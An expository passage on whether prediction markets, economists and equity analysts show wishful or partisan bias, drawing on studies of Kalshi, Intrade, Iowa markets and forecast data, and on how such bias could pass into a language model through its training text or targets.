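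Yet the prices were good forecasts: across 20 markets, prices just before the election missed the final result by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Forsythe and colleagues credit the marginal traders, whose orders set the price. They counted a trader as marginal if, on at least three days in the last three weeks of the 1988 campaign, the trader had an open offer within two cents of the market price or had an offer accepted. Only 22 people qualified. They had invested more than twice as much as the others and earned higher returns, and their trades showed no statistically significant link to the candidate they preferred.

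With so few people, however, a real link could easily go undetected. Dukakis supporters' daily net purchases of Dukakis contracts exceeded those of Bush supporters by 3.0 among the other traders and by 2.5 among marginal traders, though the second figure is much less certain. For Bush contracts, the difference was 2.7 among the other traders and 0.6 among marginal traders. These figures fit the marginal-trader account, but they would also fit a group of marginal traders with a milder form of the same bias. Forsythe and colleagues say they have no direct test.

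Crane and Strumpf provide a much larger one, based on anonymous trading records from Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange. The records cover its election contracts from 4 October 2024, when it first listed them, to election day. Buyers spent $338 million in that month. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30, and critics had argued that prices favoured Donald Trump because most traders were young men. But the money came from places where, on average, only 28% of voters chose Trump over Kamala Harris. If traders had bet the way their neighbours voted, the price would have leaned towards Harris.

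The records don't list traders' parties, so Crane and Strumpf counted a trader from a postal area that voted 80% for Trump as eight-tenths of a Republican and two-tenths of a Democrat. They compared the share of its money that each group put on Republican victories. The table gives the difference in percentage points, first weighting every trader equally and then every dollar.

| Trades per person | Share of users | Share of volume | Partisan gap by heads | Partisan gap by dollars |
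|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| More than 100 | 5.3% | 93.3% | 5.6 | −0.2 |
| **Everyone** | | | **8.0** | **0.6** |

The bottom row shows a real case like the invented town. Traders' bets followed the politics of their home areas when each trader counted equally, but hardly did when traders were weighted by dollars. These gaps are in where people put their money, not in the probabilities they believed, so they can't go straight into the formula for the tilt, but they do show which of its factors was close to zero.

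Part of the result may be mechanical. Many heavy traders make a living from small price differences and hold contracts on both sides, so their positions reveal little about what they believe. Crane and Strumpf checked this by separating traders who kept at least a tenth of their money on their less favoured side. Among people with more than 100 trades, these two-sided traders supplied four-fifths of the volume and showed no partisan gap. The one-sided traders still had a gap of 4.8 points, and of about 20 points when the comparison was limited to areas that voted more than 75% for one party. Frequent trading evidently doesn't eliminate partisanship. The price avoids this bias because most of the money belongs to people who are trying to profit from price differences rather than betting on a candidate.

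Kalshi's prices closely followed those on Polymarket, on the British betting exchange Betfair and at bookmakers. A trader who keeps Kalshi's price in line with Polymarket's will show no political leaning, even if Polymarket's price is biased. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell which exchange moved first. Their evidence shows that Kalshi's own traders added little political bias to the price, but it doesn't show that the price was unbiased.

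PredictIt, another US exchange, limited each person to $850 per contract, so it shows what may happen when the rules restrict heavy traders. In its 2016 market on Trump and Hillary Clinton, registered Republicans put 58% of their contracts on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, a gap of 22 points. The sample was only 239 people, and the gap isn't directly comparable with those in the table because it uses each trader's actual party. The nearest equivalent on Kalshi comes from areas that voted more than 75% one way, where the gap by dollars was 31 points for people with a single trade and close to zero for those with more than 100.

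In *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), David Rothschild, an economist who studies these markets, explained that the limit on PredictIt stops a very confident trader from correcting a biased price, so the price stays closer to the average trader's opinion. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because the Iowa markets allow each trader only $500 and still forecast well.

The longest record comes from *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?* (Zitzewitz, 2026), which examines returns on election bets from 1880 to 2025. According to Crane and Strumpf's summary, it found no evidence that markets overpriced candidates of either the left or the right. This is strong evidence against a bias that always favours the same side. It is weaker evidence about any single market, because traders who overpriced the left in one election and the right in another would leave an average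 close to zero. The data also don't identify traders, so they can't show whether marginal traders kept prices accurate or traders' opposing wishes cancelled out.

### Markets in which wishes survive

Elections are an easy case because about half the electorate wants each side to win, so their biases can offset each other. But almost everyone wants the economy to grow, and almost everyone in a company wants its product to ship on time. Markets on these questions may have nobody with the opposite wish to offset the bias.

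Seybert and Bloomfield (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, created this situation in a laboratory. Thirty-two students traded in groups of four. The value of each asset, in laboratory money, was $50 plus two random numbers between −25 and 25. Each trader knew only one of these numbers and had to guess the other from what people were buying and selling. For some assets, all four traders in a group would receive a bonus if the value was high and pay a penalty if it was low. For other assets, they would receive the bonus if the value was low and pay the penalty if it was high. The traders could not change the value of any asset.

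Closing prices were on average $3.38 too high when traders wanted a high value and $0.83 too low when they wanted a low one. The traders' own final estimates differed by $3.63 between the two conditions, nearly as much as the $4.20 difference in prices. Without two of the eight groups, the price difference falls to about $1.06. Such uneven results would be expected if traders pass their bias to one another, but they also make the average effect uncertain.

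The students had little reason to misjudge numbers they could see. Seybert and Bloomfield argue that the students instead bet a little too heavily on the outcome they wanted, and that others mistook those bets for information. The researchers tested this in a card game with 74 students. Those who knew roughly how many red cards were in each deck gave accurate probabilities but bet too much on the colour that would earn them a bonus. Other students had to rely on this group's bets, its stated probabilities, or both. Those who saw only the bets overestimated the chance of the colour they wanted, those who saw only the probabilities did not, and those who saw both fell in between.

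A market can therefore create wishful beliefs that its participants didn't start with. Based on the card game, when people share a wish, their stated probabilities may also be safer to rely on than their bets.

In a similar experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, ten people traded Blue certificates, which had a 30% chance of paying out, and Green ones, which paid out otherwise. In some rounds everyone would win a $2 prize if Blue paid out, and in others if Green did. With the two prices scaled to add up to 100%, Blue's average price was 35.7% when everyone wanted Blue and 33.5% when everyone wanted Green. The effect is small and comes from a single session, but it is the opposite of what hedging would produce. People who only wanted to protect themselves against risk would bet against the outcome that brings the prize, so that they win something either way.

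*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that prices were too optimistic in prediction markets that Google ran for its employees. New employees were especially likely to bet on good outcomes, and the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. Outsiders who might have profited from betting against the optimists couldn't take part. Some employees may also have bet to make a project look healthy rather than because they believed it was.

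Even so, a biased price may be the best forecast available. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes a later study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of markets at Google, Ford and a third company. They again found optimism at Google, but prices at all three companies were well calibrated overall. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a 25% lower mean squared error than those of the company's experts, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104).

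A market price can also be wrong when traders' wishes are divided, if one side has more money. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined every trade in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, an Irish exchange. One trader bet almost $7 million on Mitt Romney and lost it all. On election day, the trader's standing offers kept Barack Obama's price on Intrade at about 70% for hours, while his price on Betfair climbed. Holding Intrade's price there cost the trader more than $375,000 between 7:30 and 9 p.m. When the trader withdrew at around 9, as the polls closed in the last swing state, Intrade's price quickly jumped to Betfair's level.

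For the last few months of the campaign, Obama's price on Intrade was 5 to 10 percentage points below Betfair's. Traders could in theory have profited by buying on Intrade and selling on Betfair, but they needed separate deposits on both, had to change money into pounds, and might have had to give Betfair 2 to 5% of their winnings. An analyst can use a comparison like this without knowing the election result, because if two exchanges sell the same contract at prices 10 points apart, at least one price must be wrong.

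Rothschild and Sethi doubt that the big trader was simply hopeful. Anyone who sincerely thought Romney was underpriced could have bet on him more cheaply at Betfair, although Americans might have found that difficult. They think it more likely that the trader wanted to make the race look close, to keep up donations and turnout. In that case, motivated belief did not cause the bias in the price.

They also report that 87% of traders never switched from one candidate to the other, and offer wishful thinking as a plausible explanation. But 12% of all Intrade traders in this market made only one trade, so they couldn't have switched. Others may have stuck with a candidate because they honestly and consistently disagreed with the market. Intrade's records don't show whom each trader wanted to win, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart. Although few traders switched, the market's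 forecasts were about as well calibrated as those of the leading poll-based forecasters.

Many markets attract too little money to make correcting them worthwhile. *Building the truth machine* reports that in most political contracts, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept exceeds 20% of the price midway between them. With a 20% gap and a midpoint of 60 cents, traders can buy at 66 cents and sell at 54. Someone certain that the true chance is 55% can't trade profitably at those prices, so a 5-point error in the midpoint can last indefinitely. But a wide gap doesn't prove that a forecast is bad, since traders also stay away when a price is already right.

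In 2024, Kalshi's 24 contracts on individual House of Representatives seats drew only $236,000 in total trading. Their average Brier score was 0.241, worse than the 0.192 of FiveThirtyEight's polling model. Low volume is a plausible reason, but the contracts traded for only six days, and the result could also be bad luck. A large market can also have unsound prices. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* argues that prices in the 2020 presidential markets were irrational and biased even though the markets had many traders.

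### Why one election settles little

In the last month of the 2024 campaign, Trump's price averaged about 57% on Kalshi and 59.5% on Polymarket, while the main poll-based models gave him 50 or 51%. Trump won. Kalshi's average Brier score for the national race was 0.185 and Polymarket's was 0.166, both better than the models' scores of 0.241 to 0.252. These scores don't show that the markets had no bias towards Trump, because once he won, any forecast that had given him a higher chance would score better, whether or not bias had raised it.

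The scores can't support that conclusion. If Harris had won, a steady forecast of 57% for Trump would have scored 0.325 and one of 50% would have scored 0.25, so the models would have looked better with the same forecasts. A price that Trump's supporters had inflated to 67% would have scored 0.109 when Trump won, better than any of the real ones. When there is only one outcome, any bias that happens to favour the winner improves the Brier score.

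Trump's win counts slightly in the markets' favour. It had a 57% chance of happening if Kalshi was right and a 50% chance if the models were, so the evidence favours Kalshi by 57 to 50. Someone who thought the two equally credible before the election should now think there is a 53% chance that Kalshi's forecast was the better one. To show reliably that prices are 7 points too high, an analyst would need about 200 independent elections, which would take 800 years at one presidential race every four years.

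Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but this is weaker evidence than seven independent wins would be, because a single national swing towards Trump affected all of them. Crane and Strumpf accept that the state and Senate results largely reflect the same event.

They also compare the prices people paid with how often their contracts won, but this comparison can make a badly biased price look fair when traders buy both sides about equally often. Traders with more than 5,000 trades bought almost equally often on both sides. They paid prices that implied they would win 51.8% of the time, and they won 50.8% of the time. Anyone who trades this way will win about half their bets and pay about 50 cents on average, whatever the price of each side. For example, if Trump's contract costs 67 cents and Harris's costs 33, a trader who buys one of each pays a dollar and gets a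 dollar back.

Large bets by one person present the same difficulty. During the 2024 campaign, one trader reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket, where the price for Trump was 2.4 points higher than at Kalshi. This trader won and the one who backed Romney on Intrade lost, but we can't tell from either outcome whether the bet had pushed the price away from the true chance.

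The US midterm elections of November 2026 added many more contests. Markets correctly favoured the Democrats, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reports that they largely beat late polls at picking the winners of several key races. But a *New York Times* statistical analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the campaign markets did no better than forecasts built on polls and other indicators, and that they pulled ahead only near election day, when polls and forecasts were out of date.

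Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the markets' big misses in Wisconsin, Brazil and Serbia earlier in the year. A single miss, like a single hit, proves little, because candidates with a 10% chance should win one time in ten. Newspapers also have good reason to report surprises rather than contests that went as expected.

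None of these reports tests for wishful thinking. An analyst would do that by averaging the signed errors of the Republican contracts across every race. Races on the same night share a national swing, so even several hundred of them provide far less information than the same number of independent races would. Elections from different years and countries are more informative.

### Price errors that need no wish

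A market price that is consistently wrong may not reflect wishful thinking, because traders can make three other systematic errors whether or not they care who wins.

Longshot bias is well documented on the largest exchanges. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, found it in the prices of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, although prices became more accurate as markets approached their close. Part of the cause may be that the same money buys more contracts for a longshot than against it. With $10, a trader who thinks a 10-cent contract is too cheap can buy 100, while one who thinks it too expensive has to buy the opposite contract at 90 cents and can afford only 11. If equally rich traders disagree about a longshot, those who believe in it can therefore move the price much more. Forsythe and colleagues attribute this argument to Potters and Wit, but found no such pattern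 in the Iowa prices.

This bias complicates one of the most striking figures from Kalshi in 2024. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money in the main presidential contracts on Harris, and lost an average of 56 cents per dollar traded across all the election markets. They may have been hopeful Democrats, but Harris was also the underdog, at about 40 cents, and people from Republican areas favored her too. In places that voted more than 75% for Trump, single-trade users put only 47% of their money on Republican victories, compared with 15% in places that voted more than 75% for Harris. That difference follows local politics, as wishful betting would. A taste for cheap contracts is a plausible explanation for why both groups leaned towards Democrats.

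Compression is a broader error, in which prices across the whole range sit too close to 50%. For example, candidates priced at 70% might win 75% of the time, and those priced at 30% might win 25%. Fees and limits on stakes can cause this by making it unprofitable to push a price to 0 or 100%. Crane and Strumpf describe an example from 2020. A trader following FiveThirtyEight's forecasts on PredictIt would have made money only on near-certain contracts, because the exchange's rules kept their prices below a dollar. Distant events have a similar problem, because a contract sure to pay $1 in a year isn't attractive at 97 cents if a savings account pays more.

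A simple formula describes compression. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a price of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Then:

true odds = (market odds)^*k*

If *k* is 1, prices are accurate. If *k* is 1.3, market odds of 2.33 correspond to true odds of 3, or a probability of 75%. Compression leaves 50-cent contracts correctly priced because their odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1.

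Yes-bias leads traders to buy too many "yes" contracts, which may explain the small overpricing in Manifold's markets about outside events. Forsythe and colleagues saw extreme overbuying in the laboratory. One Blue and one Green certificate together always paid 1,000 units of laboratory money, yet the pair usually sold for 1,200 to 1,300. Prices were too high even in rounds without a prize, when nobody had a reason to want either colour.

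Traders on real exchanges can correct this error more easily than they can correct wishful thinking. If contracts on all the candidates cost more than a dollar in total, a trader can sell the whole set and make a profit whoever wins. One Intrade trader did this with 22 presidential contracts and made almost $62,000 while never risking more than $10,000. Wishful thinking creates no such opportunity. If Trump's contract is 10 cents too high and Harris's is 10 cents too low, the two still add up to a dollar. To profit from the error, a trader has to bet on Harris and may lose.

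An analyst with enough resolved contracts can distinguish these errors by sorting prices by party and level. The table below uses invented numbers to show how often the events would happen under each error. It covers "yes" contracts from many races in which most of the money comes from people who want party A to win.

| Error in the price | Party A at 50% | Party B at 50% | Party A at 80% | Party B at 80% |
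|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Compression (*k* = 1.3) | 50% | 50% | 86% | 86% |
| Overbetting on "yes" by 5 points | 45% | 45% | 75% | 75% |
| Wishful tilt of 5 points towards A | 45% | 55% | 75% | 85% |

Only wishful thinking affects the two parties' contracts differently. Contracts priced near 50% are the most useful for detecting it, because compression can't affect them and longshot bias can affect them only slightly. Comparing the two parties' contracts at the same price then cancels out any general preference for "yes". The analyst needs to know which party the traders with most of the money wanted to win, and needs hundreds of independent races to detect a bias of 5 points. This comparison isn't possible in a company market where everyone wants the same outcome. There the analyst has to look for questions on which "yes" is bad news, such as whether a product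 will be late, and check whether their prices are too low.

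## Checking professional forecasts and market commentary

Much of what language models learn about people's expectations comes from text such as analysts' reports, economists' forecasts, financial news and investors' posts. Few of these texts give a probability, and their writers seldom say which outcome they want. But professionals usually sign their forecasts, so researchers can look up a forecaster's political party or employer and use it as a rough guide to which outcome the forecaster wants.

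### Economists and the party in power

*The Wall Street Journal* regularly surveys economists at banks, consulting firms and universities, and publishes each forecast under the economist's name. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) matched these economists with records of political donations, voter registration and political appointments. An earlier version of the paper, by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), covers 1986 to 2023 and identifies a party for 111 of the 233 forecasters, 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans. The table shows their average forecasts of economic growth two quarters ahead.

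| President's party | Democratic economists | Republican economists |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2.60% | 2.64% |
| Republican | 2.68% | 3.11% |

Republican and Democratic forecasters made almost the same forecasts under Democratic presidents, but Republicans expected about 0.4 percentage points more growth under Republican presidents. The 2025 version of the paper puts this gap at 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is 10 to 15% of average growth according to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025). No single presidency accounts for the gap.

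Democratic economists showed no matching optimism when their own party was in power, so readers can't count on opposite biases to cancel out in the average forecast. If the Democrats' forecasts were unbiased, the average across the two equally large groups would be about 0.2 points too high under Republican presidents.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Under Republican presidents, the average Republican forecast missed actual growth by 3.16 points and the average Democratic one by 2.96. But Republicans were also slightly less accurate under Democratic presidents (1.39 against 1.33). The increase in their disadvantage under Republican presidents is statistically significant when the comparison controls for the forecaster and the date, but not in a simple comparison of individual forecasters. The 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic also struck under Republican presidents, so anyone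 who had expected more growth in those years, for whatever reason, would have been less accurate.

It is also unclear whether these economists were thinking wishfully. Kay and colleagues found that Republicans became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate, and they attribute the gap to different beliefs about what tax cuts do. Someone can hold such a belief without wanting it to be true. If the gap came from economists hoping their own party would succeed, Democrats should have been more optimistic under Democratic presidents, and both groups should have predicted lower unemployment under presidents of their own party. The researchers found no partisan gap in forecasts of unemployment, inflation or interest rates. They suggest that growth is harder to forecast, so economists rely more on their political beliefs when predicting it. A forecaster may also mislead on purpose.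 *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, on the Brexit referendum, models a forecaster who can lie to influence the vote but risks losing a reputation for honesty.

Crane and Strumpf contrast these economists with Kalshi's markets, which have predicted inflation and unemployment at least as accurately as a survey of professionals. But the partisan gap appeared only in forecasts of growth, so this accuracy doesn't show that a market would remove the gap.

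### Forecasts about single companies

Brokerages employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings. In *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, Duchin and Lee (2026) used voter registration records to identify the political parties of US analysts and chief executives, then compared analysts who covered the same company in the same year. Analysts from a different party than the chief executive made earnings forecasts that were up to 10% lower and had errors 12 to 15% larger. The party of the company's previous chief executive made no difference, so a lasting feature of the company is less likely to explain the result.

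The 10% figure may exaggerate the typical effect, because percentages become very large when a company's expected earnings are close to zero. The gap was only about 0.04 of the standard deviation across all forecasts for a company. But share prices reacted about as strongly to these analysts' new forecasts as to other analysts', so investors apparently did not correct for the bias.

A more familiar complaint is that analysts are too optimistic about companies in general. *Financial Analysts 25% Optimistic?* (LeCompte) summarises a 2016 study of 7,434 companies in 70 countries. Forecasts of earnings a year ahead were on average 25.3% too high, but the median error was only 3.3%. Most of the average error came from companies whose earnings fell, which were also the most likely to disappoint analysts, so the average is a poor guide to a typical forecast. In a sample from 2007 to 2025 that excludes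 extreme values, earnings fell short of analysts' forecasts by an average of 0.03% of the share price, and the median result was slightly better than forecast. A developer who cut every earnings forecast by a fifth to correct for optimism would make most of them worse.

### How a distorted belief can cause opposite errors

That sample comes from Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*. It contains 16,687 cases in which an analyst forecast a company's earnings and its capital expenditure (spending on assets such as buildings and equipment) on the same day. The researchers compared how far analysts had revised each forecast over the past year with the error that remained. For every dollar analysts added to an earnings forecast, actual earnings were on average about 6 cents above the new forecast. For every dollar they added to a spending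 forecast, actual spending was about 7 cents below it. The same analysts had underreacted to news about earnings and overreacted to news about spending.

Forecasts averaged across analysts showed the same pattern, with figures of 11 cents and 2.5 cents, though the second is only weakly significant. These effects are small, and revisions explain less than 1% of the variation in individual analysts' errors.

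Banerjee and colleagues explain both errors with a model in which analysts want to be accurate but also want to stay close to the average forecast. Each analyst has some private information and some public information, and is unsure how reliable either is. Believing that the information is good lets the analyst look forward to making an accurate forecast. This resembles the pleasure of hope in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, except that the analyst hopes to be well informed rather than hoping for a particular result. Trusting the information too much also makes the forecast worse. The analyst therefore holds the belief that maximises:

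expected payoff according to the belief + *ψ* × expected payoff in reality

*ψ* (psi) is the penalty for holding a distorted belief. Analysts judge their information realistically when *ψ* is high and trust it too much when *ψ* is low.

An invented example with only private information shows how this affects a forecast. Several analysts expect a company to spend $100 million. Each then hears a tip from a different supplier, and one is told the company will spend $120 million. The tip is as reliable as the original estimate, so the best forecast is halfway between them, at $110 million. But the analyst also wants to stay close to colleagues' forecasts, which the analyst expects to average $104 million. If the analyst gives closeness to that average half as much weight as accuracy, the analyst will publish $108 million. The table shows what happens if all the analysts trust their tips more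 than they should. Reliability here means the inverse of the variance of the tip's error.

| How reliable analysts think their tips are | Published forecast | Average outcome after such a tip |
|---|---|---|
| As reliable as they really are | $108 million | $110 million |
| 1.5 times as reliable | $110 million | $110 million |
| 3 times as reliable | $113 million | $110 million |

The first row shows an underreaction and the last shows an overreaction. In the middle row, too much trust in the tip exactly offsets the wish to stay near the crowd. A test that finds neither underreaction nor overreaction therefore doesn't prove that analysts' beliefs are accurate.

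Banerjee and colleagues argue that *ψ* is high for earnings, because companies report them within months and analysts' careers depend on predicting them. It is low for capital expenditure, which takes longer to check and matters less to employers. At intermediate values of *ψ*, individual analysts overreact while their average forecast underreacts. This can happen because averaging cancels the random errors in different people's tips, so forecasts should respond more strongly to the average tip than to any single one. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in forecasts of the wider economy.

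The model accounts for both errors with one parameter, which nobody has measured. The researchers infer it from circumstances. Overreaction was stronger in forecasts three or more years ahead, which take longer to check. It was also stronger among analysts who had followed a company for longer, who the researchers say face less scrutiny. But experienced analysts may be more overconfident, and distant forecasts may be harder for other reasons. The researchers reply that rival theories, such as slow updating or exaggerated reactions to striking news, each explain only one of the two errors.

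The model also doesn't explain optimism. An analyst who trusts information too much will overreact to bad news as well as good, so the errors needn't favour the outcome anyone wants. In this model, the underreaction in earnings forecasts comes from an incentive to stay near the average, and the analysts' private beliefs may be nearly accurate.

### Whether analysts believe what they publish

According to the incentive account, analysts publish higher forecasts than they believe because optimism helps their careers, their access to companies or their employer's business. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. After controlling for accuracy, they found that analysts who often forecast above the average were 90% more likely to move to a more prestigious brokerage and 38% less likely to move to a less prestigious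 one. Extremely accurate analysts were also 52% more likely to move up, but accuracy mattered less both for analysts covering companies whose shares their own brokerage had helped to sell and during the stock boom of the late 1990s.

More recent work also connects forecasts with careers and incentives. *Analyst Incentives* (Green, 2025) uses career data from LinkedIn and finds tentative evidence of a causal link between forecast errors and promotions. *Gender composition and conflicts of interest in the financial industry* (Charalambous, Duboisée de Ricquebourg and colleagues) finds that brokerages with more women set less optimistic price targets, especially where analysts have incentives to inflate them.

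Analysts also depend on the companies they cover for information. In a survey of 365 analysts by Brown, Call and colleagues (2013), respondents said good relationships with management were fundamental to their success and private phone calls were the most useful form of contact. Ke and Yu (2006) conclude that some analysts bias their earnings forecasts to win access to management. Their results held whether or not the analyst's brokerage had an investment banking business.

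Career records can't show whether the successful optimists were sincere. Hong and Kubik recount that Jonathan Cohen was unwilling to follow companies' optimistic projections, and that after he left Merrill Lynch, the firm hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow them. A brokerage that wanted optimism could have hired someone who believed the projections or someone who only repeated them.

An analyst reveals more by giving different audiences different messages. A research summary by the CFA Institute (2014) describes analysts whose employers had ties to the companies they covered. They recommended these companies' shares more favorably than other analysts did, yet issued at least as many negative earnings forecasts. If they had sincerely been more optimistic, their forecasts should have been more positive too.

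The timing of forecasts can also reveal deliberate bias. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* finds that when a bank might later employ analysts, their first forecast of the year for it is relatively optimistic and their last is relatively pessimistic. The same analysts don't do this for banks that are unlikely to hire them. Wishful thinking would not produce this pattern, but the pattern would please the bank's managers, because a low final forecast is easy to beat.

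Other evidence suggests sincere error. Steve Glover of Brigham Young University tested more than 150 business students who had no incentive to bias their earnings forecasts. He concluded that forecasts lean towards the accompanying share recommendation and that most analysts don't do this on purpose. A person who has just read or written "buy" may interpret the figures more favourably, even without wanting the company to do well.

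The political gap between analysts and chief executives is also hard to explain by incentives, because an analyst who makes a low forecast could lose access to management. Duchin and Lee think politics affects how analysts interpret what they hear. Analysts from a different party than the chief executive reacted more strongly to the executive's negative remarks about the company, but less strongly to negative remarks about the economy. The analysts didn't need to know the executive's party to react this way.

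A base model trained on an analyst's report learns to predict the published figure whether or not the analyst believed it. If the reports name the brokerages and describe their business ties, the model may also learn which brokerages tend to publish higher forecasts, without learning why.

How to correct a biased forecast depends on why it is biased. If analysts shade their forecasts on purpose, their real opinion may appear somewhere else, such as in an earnings forecast that is less positive than the recommendation beside it. The shading may also change when the incentives do, so a correction that worked for reports from the late 1990s could be wrong for later ones. Jin (2024), in *Does Competition Improve Information Quality*, estimates that rewarding analysts for being more accurate than their peers reduces their errors but also makes their forecasts noisier, because they try to stand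 out. If analysts sincerely believe a biased forecast, they have no more accurate private figure to find, so the correction has to come from resolved outcomes or from people without the same bias.

### How a text collection weights opinions

A market price gives more weight to people who bet more money. A text collection gives more weight to people who publish more words. If everyone's posts are equally long, the average opinion in the collection is:

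average opinion in text = sum of (number of posts × belief) ÷ total number of posts

In this invented example, fifty people discuss whether a company will meet its sales target. The true chance is 40%. Ten experienced traders know this and write one post each. Forty enthusiastic customers believe the chance is 80% and write six posts each.

| Group | People | Stake per person | Posts per person | Belief | Share of people | Share of money | Share of posts |
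|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 10 | $9,000 | 1 | 40% | 20% | 90% | 4% |
| Enthusiasts | 40 | $250 | 6 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 96% |

The average belief is 44% when weighted by money, 72% when each person counts equally, and 78.4% when weighted by posts. The enthusiasts barely affect the price but write nearly all the text about the company that a model would learn from.

A base model may not learn the 78.4% average, because it learns how often people write each number. If every post states its author's belief, the model should predict "80%" about 96% of the time and "40%" about 4% of the time. A user who takes the model's most likely answer will get 80%. Counting each author once wouldn't change this, because four out of five authors still say 80%. The model might give the traders' answer if the prompt resembled a trader's post.

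Real markets have similar imbalances. On Kalshi in 2024, frequent traders supplied nearly all the money but were only about a twentieth of users, so they would have written only about a twentieth of the text if every user had written one comment of the same length.

Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024) note in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* that earlier research found analysts often make overly optimistic public recommendations to encourage small investors to trade, while giving fund managers useful information through personal contacts. A model trained on public text would learn from the recommendations but not from the private information.

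Analysts who sound confident may also be less accurate. The forum thread *Equity Analysts* reproduces a press report on the working paper *Empty vessels make the most noise*, which examined how 727 analysts described themselves on LinkedIn. Those who used a more positive tone made less accurate earnings forecasts. This is a reason not to treat confident language as a sign of accuracy, but it doesn't show that these analysts published more or that their forecasts were too high.

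Choosing reports from only a few brokerages can add a political imbalance. Duchin and Lee found that nearly 70% of analysts who left a brokerage joined one whose analysts shared their party. Thousands of reports from one large brokerage could therefore mostly reflect one party's views.

Duchin and Lee also provide some direct evidence of partisan slant in wording. They used a language model to classify executives' sentences from calls with analysts. Chief executives made more negative statements about their companies and the economy when the president belonged to the other party. Their positive statements showed no such difference, possibly because executives emphasise good news whoever is president.

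None of these studies measures bullish or partisan slant in financial news or in ordinary investors' posts, so the enthusiasts in the example may not be typical. Researchers could test for bullish slant using posts whose authors say whether they own the shares. Since people buy shares they already expect to rise, researchers would have to follow the same authors over time, as the repeated election surveys did, and check whether they become more optimistic after buying.

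## Which training signals pass the bias to a model

If a mayoral candidate's true chance of winning is 60%, a model could be trained to match a supporter's forecast of 70%, a prediction market price of 63 cents, or the result of the vote, recorded as 1 or 0. The developer's choice of target largely determines whether the model learns to make wishful forecasts.

### What a model learns from each target

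Suppose the developer penalises the squared difference between the model's forecast *q* and the training target. The average penalty has two parts:

expected squared error = variance of the targets + (*q* − average target)²

The variance doesn't depend on *q*, and the other term is zero when *q* equals the average target. With enough data, the model therefore learns the average target among questions it can't distinguish. If human forecasts equal the true probability *p* plus a tilt *b*, that average is *p* + *b*, so a model trained on the supporters' forecasts learns 70%. A resolved outcome is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its average is *p*. A model trained on many outcomes therefore learns 60%, even if everyone in town expected 70%.

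The logarithmic score leads to the same answers. Plain distance, which isn't a proper score, teaches the median target instead.

Opposite biases can cancel if the prompts don't distinguish supporters' forecasts from opponents'. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of supporters saying 70% and opponents saying 50% learns 60%. If the prompt names the forum where each forecast appeared, the model can learn 70% for the supporters' forum and 50% for the opponents'. A test with neutral prompts might then find no bias, even though naming the supporters' forum would produce it.

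### How many outcomes it takes to beat a biased forecast

The drawback of outcomes is luck. A model that has seen *n* similar questions can only estimate *p* from the share of events that happened, and that share has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A tilt in human forecasts adds a squared error of *b*², however many forecasts the developer collects. The two errors are equal when:

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *b*²

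For events with a 60% chance, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24, which gives these break-even points:

| Tilt in the human forecasts | Squared tilt | Similar questions needed for outcomes to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 2,400 |
| 3 points | 0.0009 | 267 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 96 |
| 10 points | 0.0100 | 24 |

When a model trains on fewer than 267 similar questions, forecasts that are 3 percentage points too hopeful are a more accurate target than the actual outcomes. If the forecasts are 10 points too hopeful, outcomes become the more accurate target after 24 questions.

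*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* found the same trade-off in a simulation. The example is a December forecast about a space launch, with a test in February and the result in March. December's market prices gave the best estimate of the true chance when there were few similar events, but outcomes gave the best estimate when there were many. The larger the error that traders shared, the fewer outcomes it took to beat the prices.

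The break-even formula assumes that the *n* questions have the same probability and that the model treats them as similar. Nobody can count the past events that resemble a given presidential election, because a model may learn something about it from elections abroad or even from football. The formula also assumes that human forecasts have no error except the tilt, but this matters little. Adding a random error of about 10 points to each forecast would lower the break-even point for a 3-point tilt only from 267 to 256.

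Independence matters much more. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the average outcome cannot fall below 0.01 × 0.24, or 0.0024. That is more than the squared error from a 3-point tilt, so outcomes would never become the more accurate signal, however many questions the developer added. *Advancing Event Forecasting* gives the example of a model trained on economic questions from a boom, which may forecast badly in a downturn because all of its training outcomes came from the same good period.

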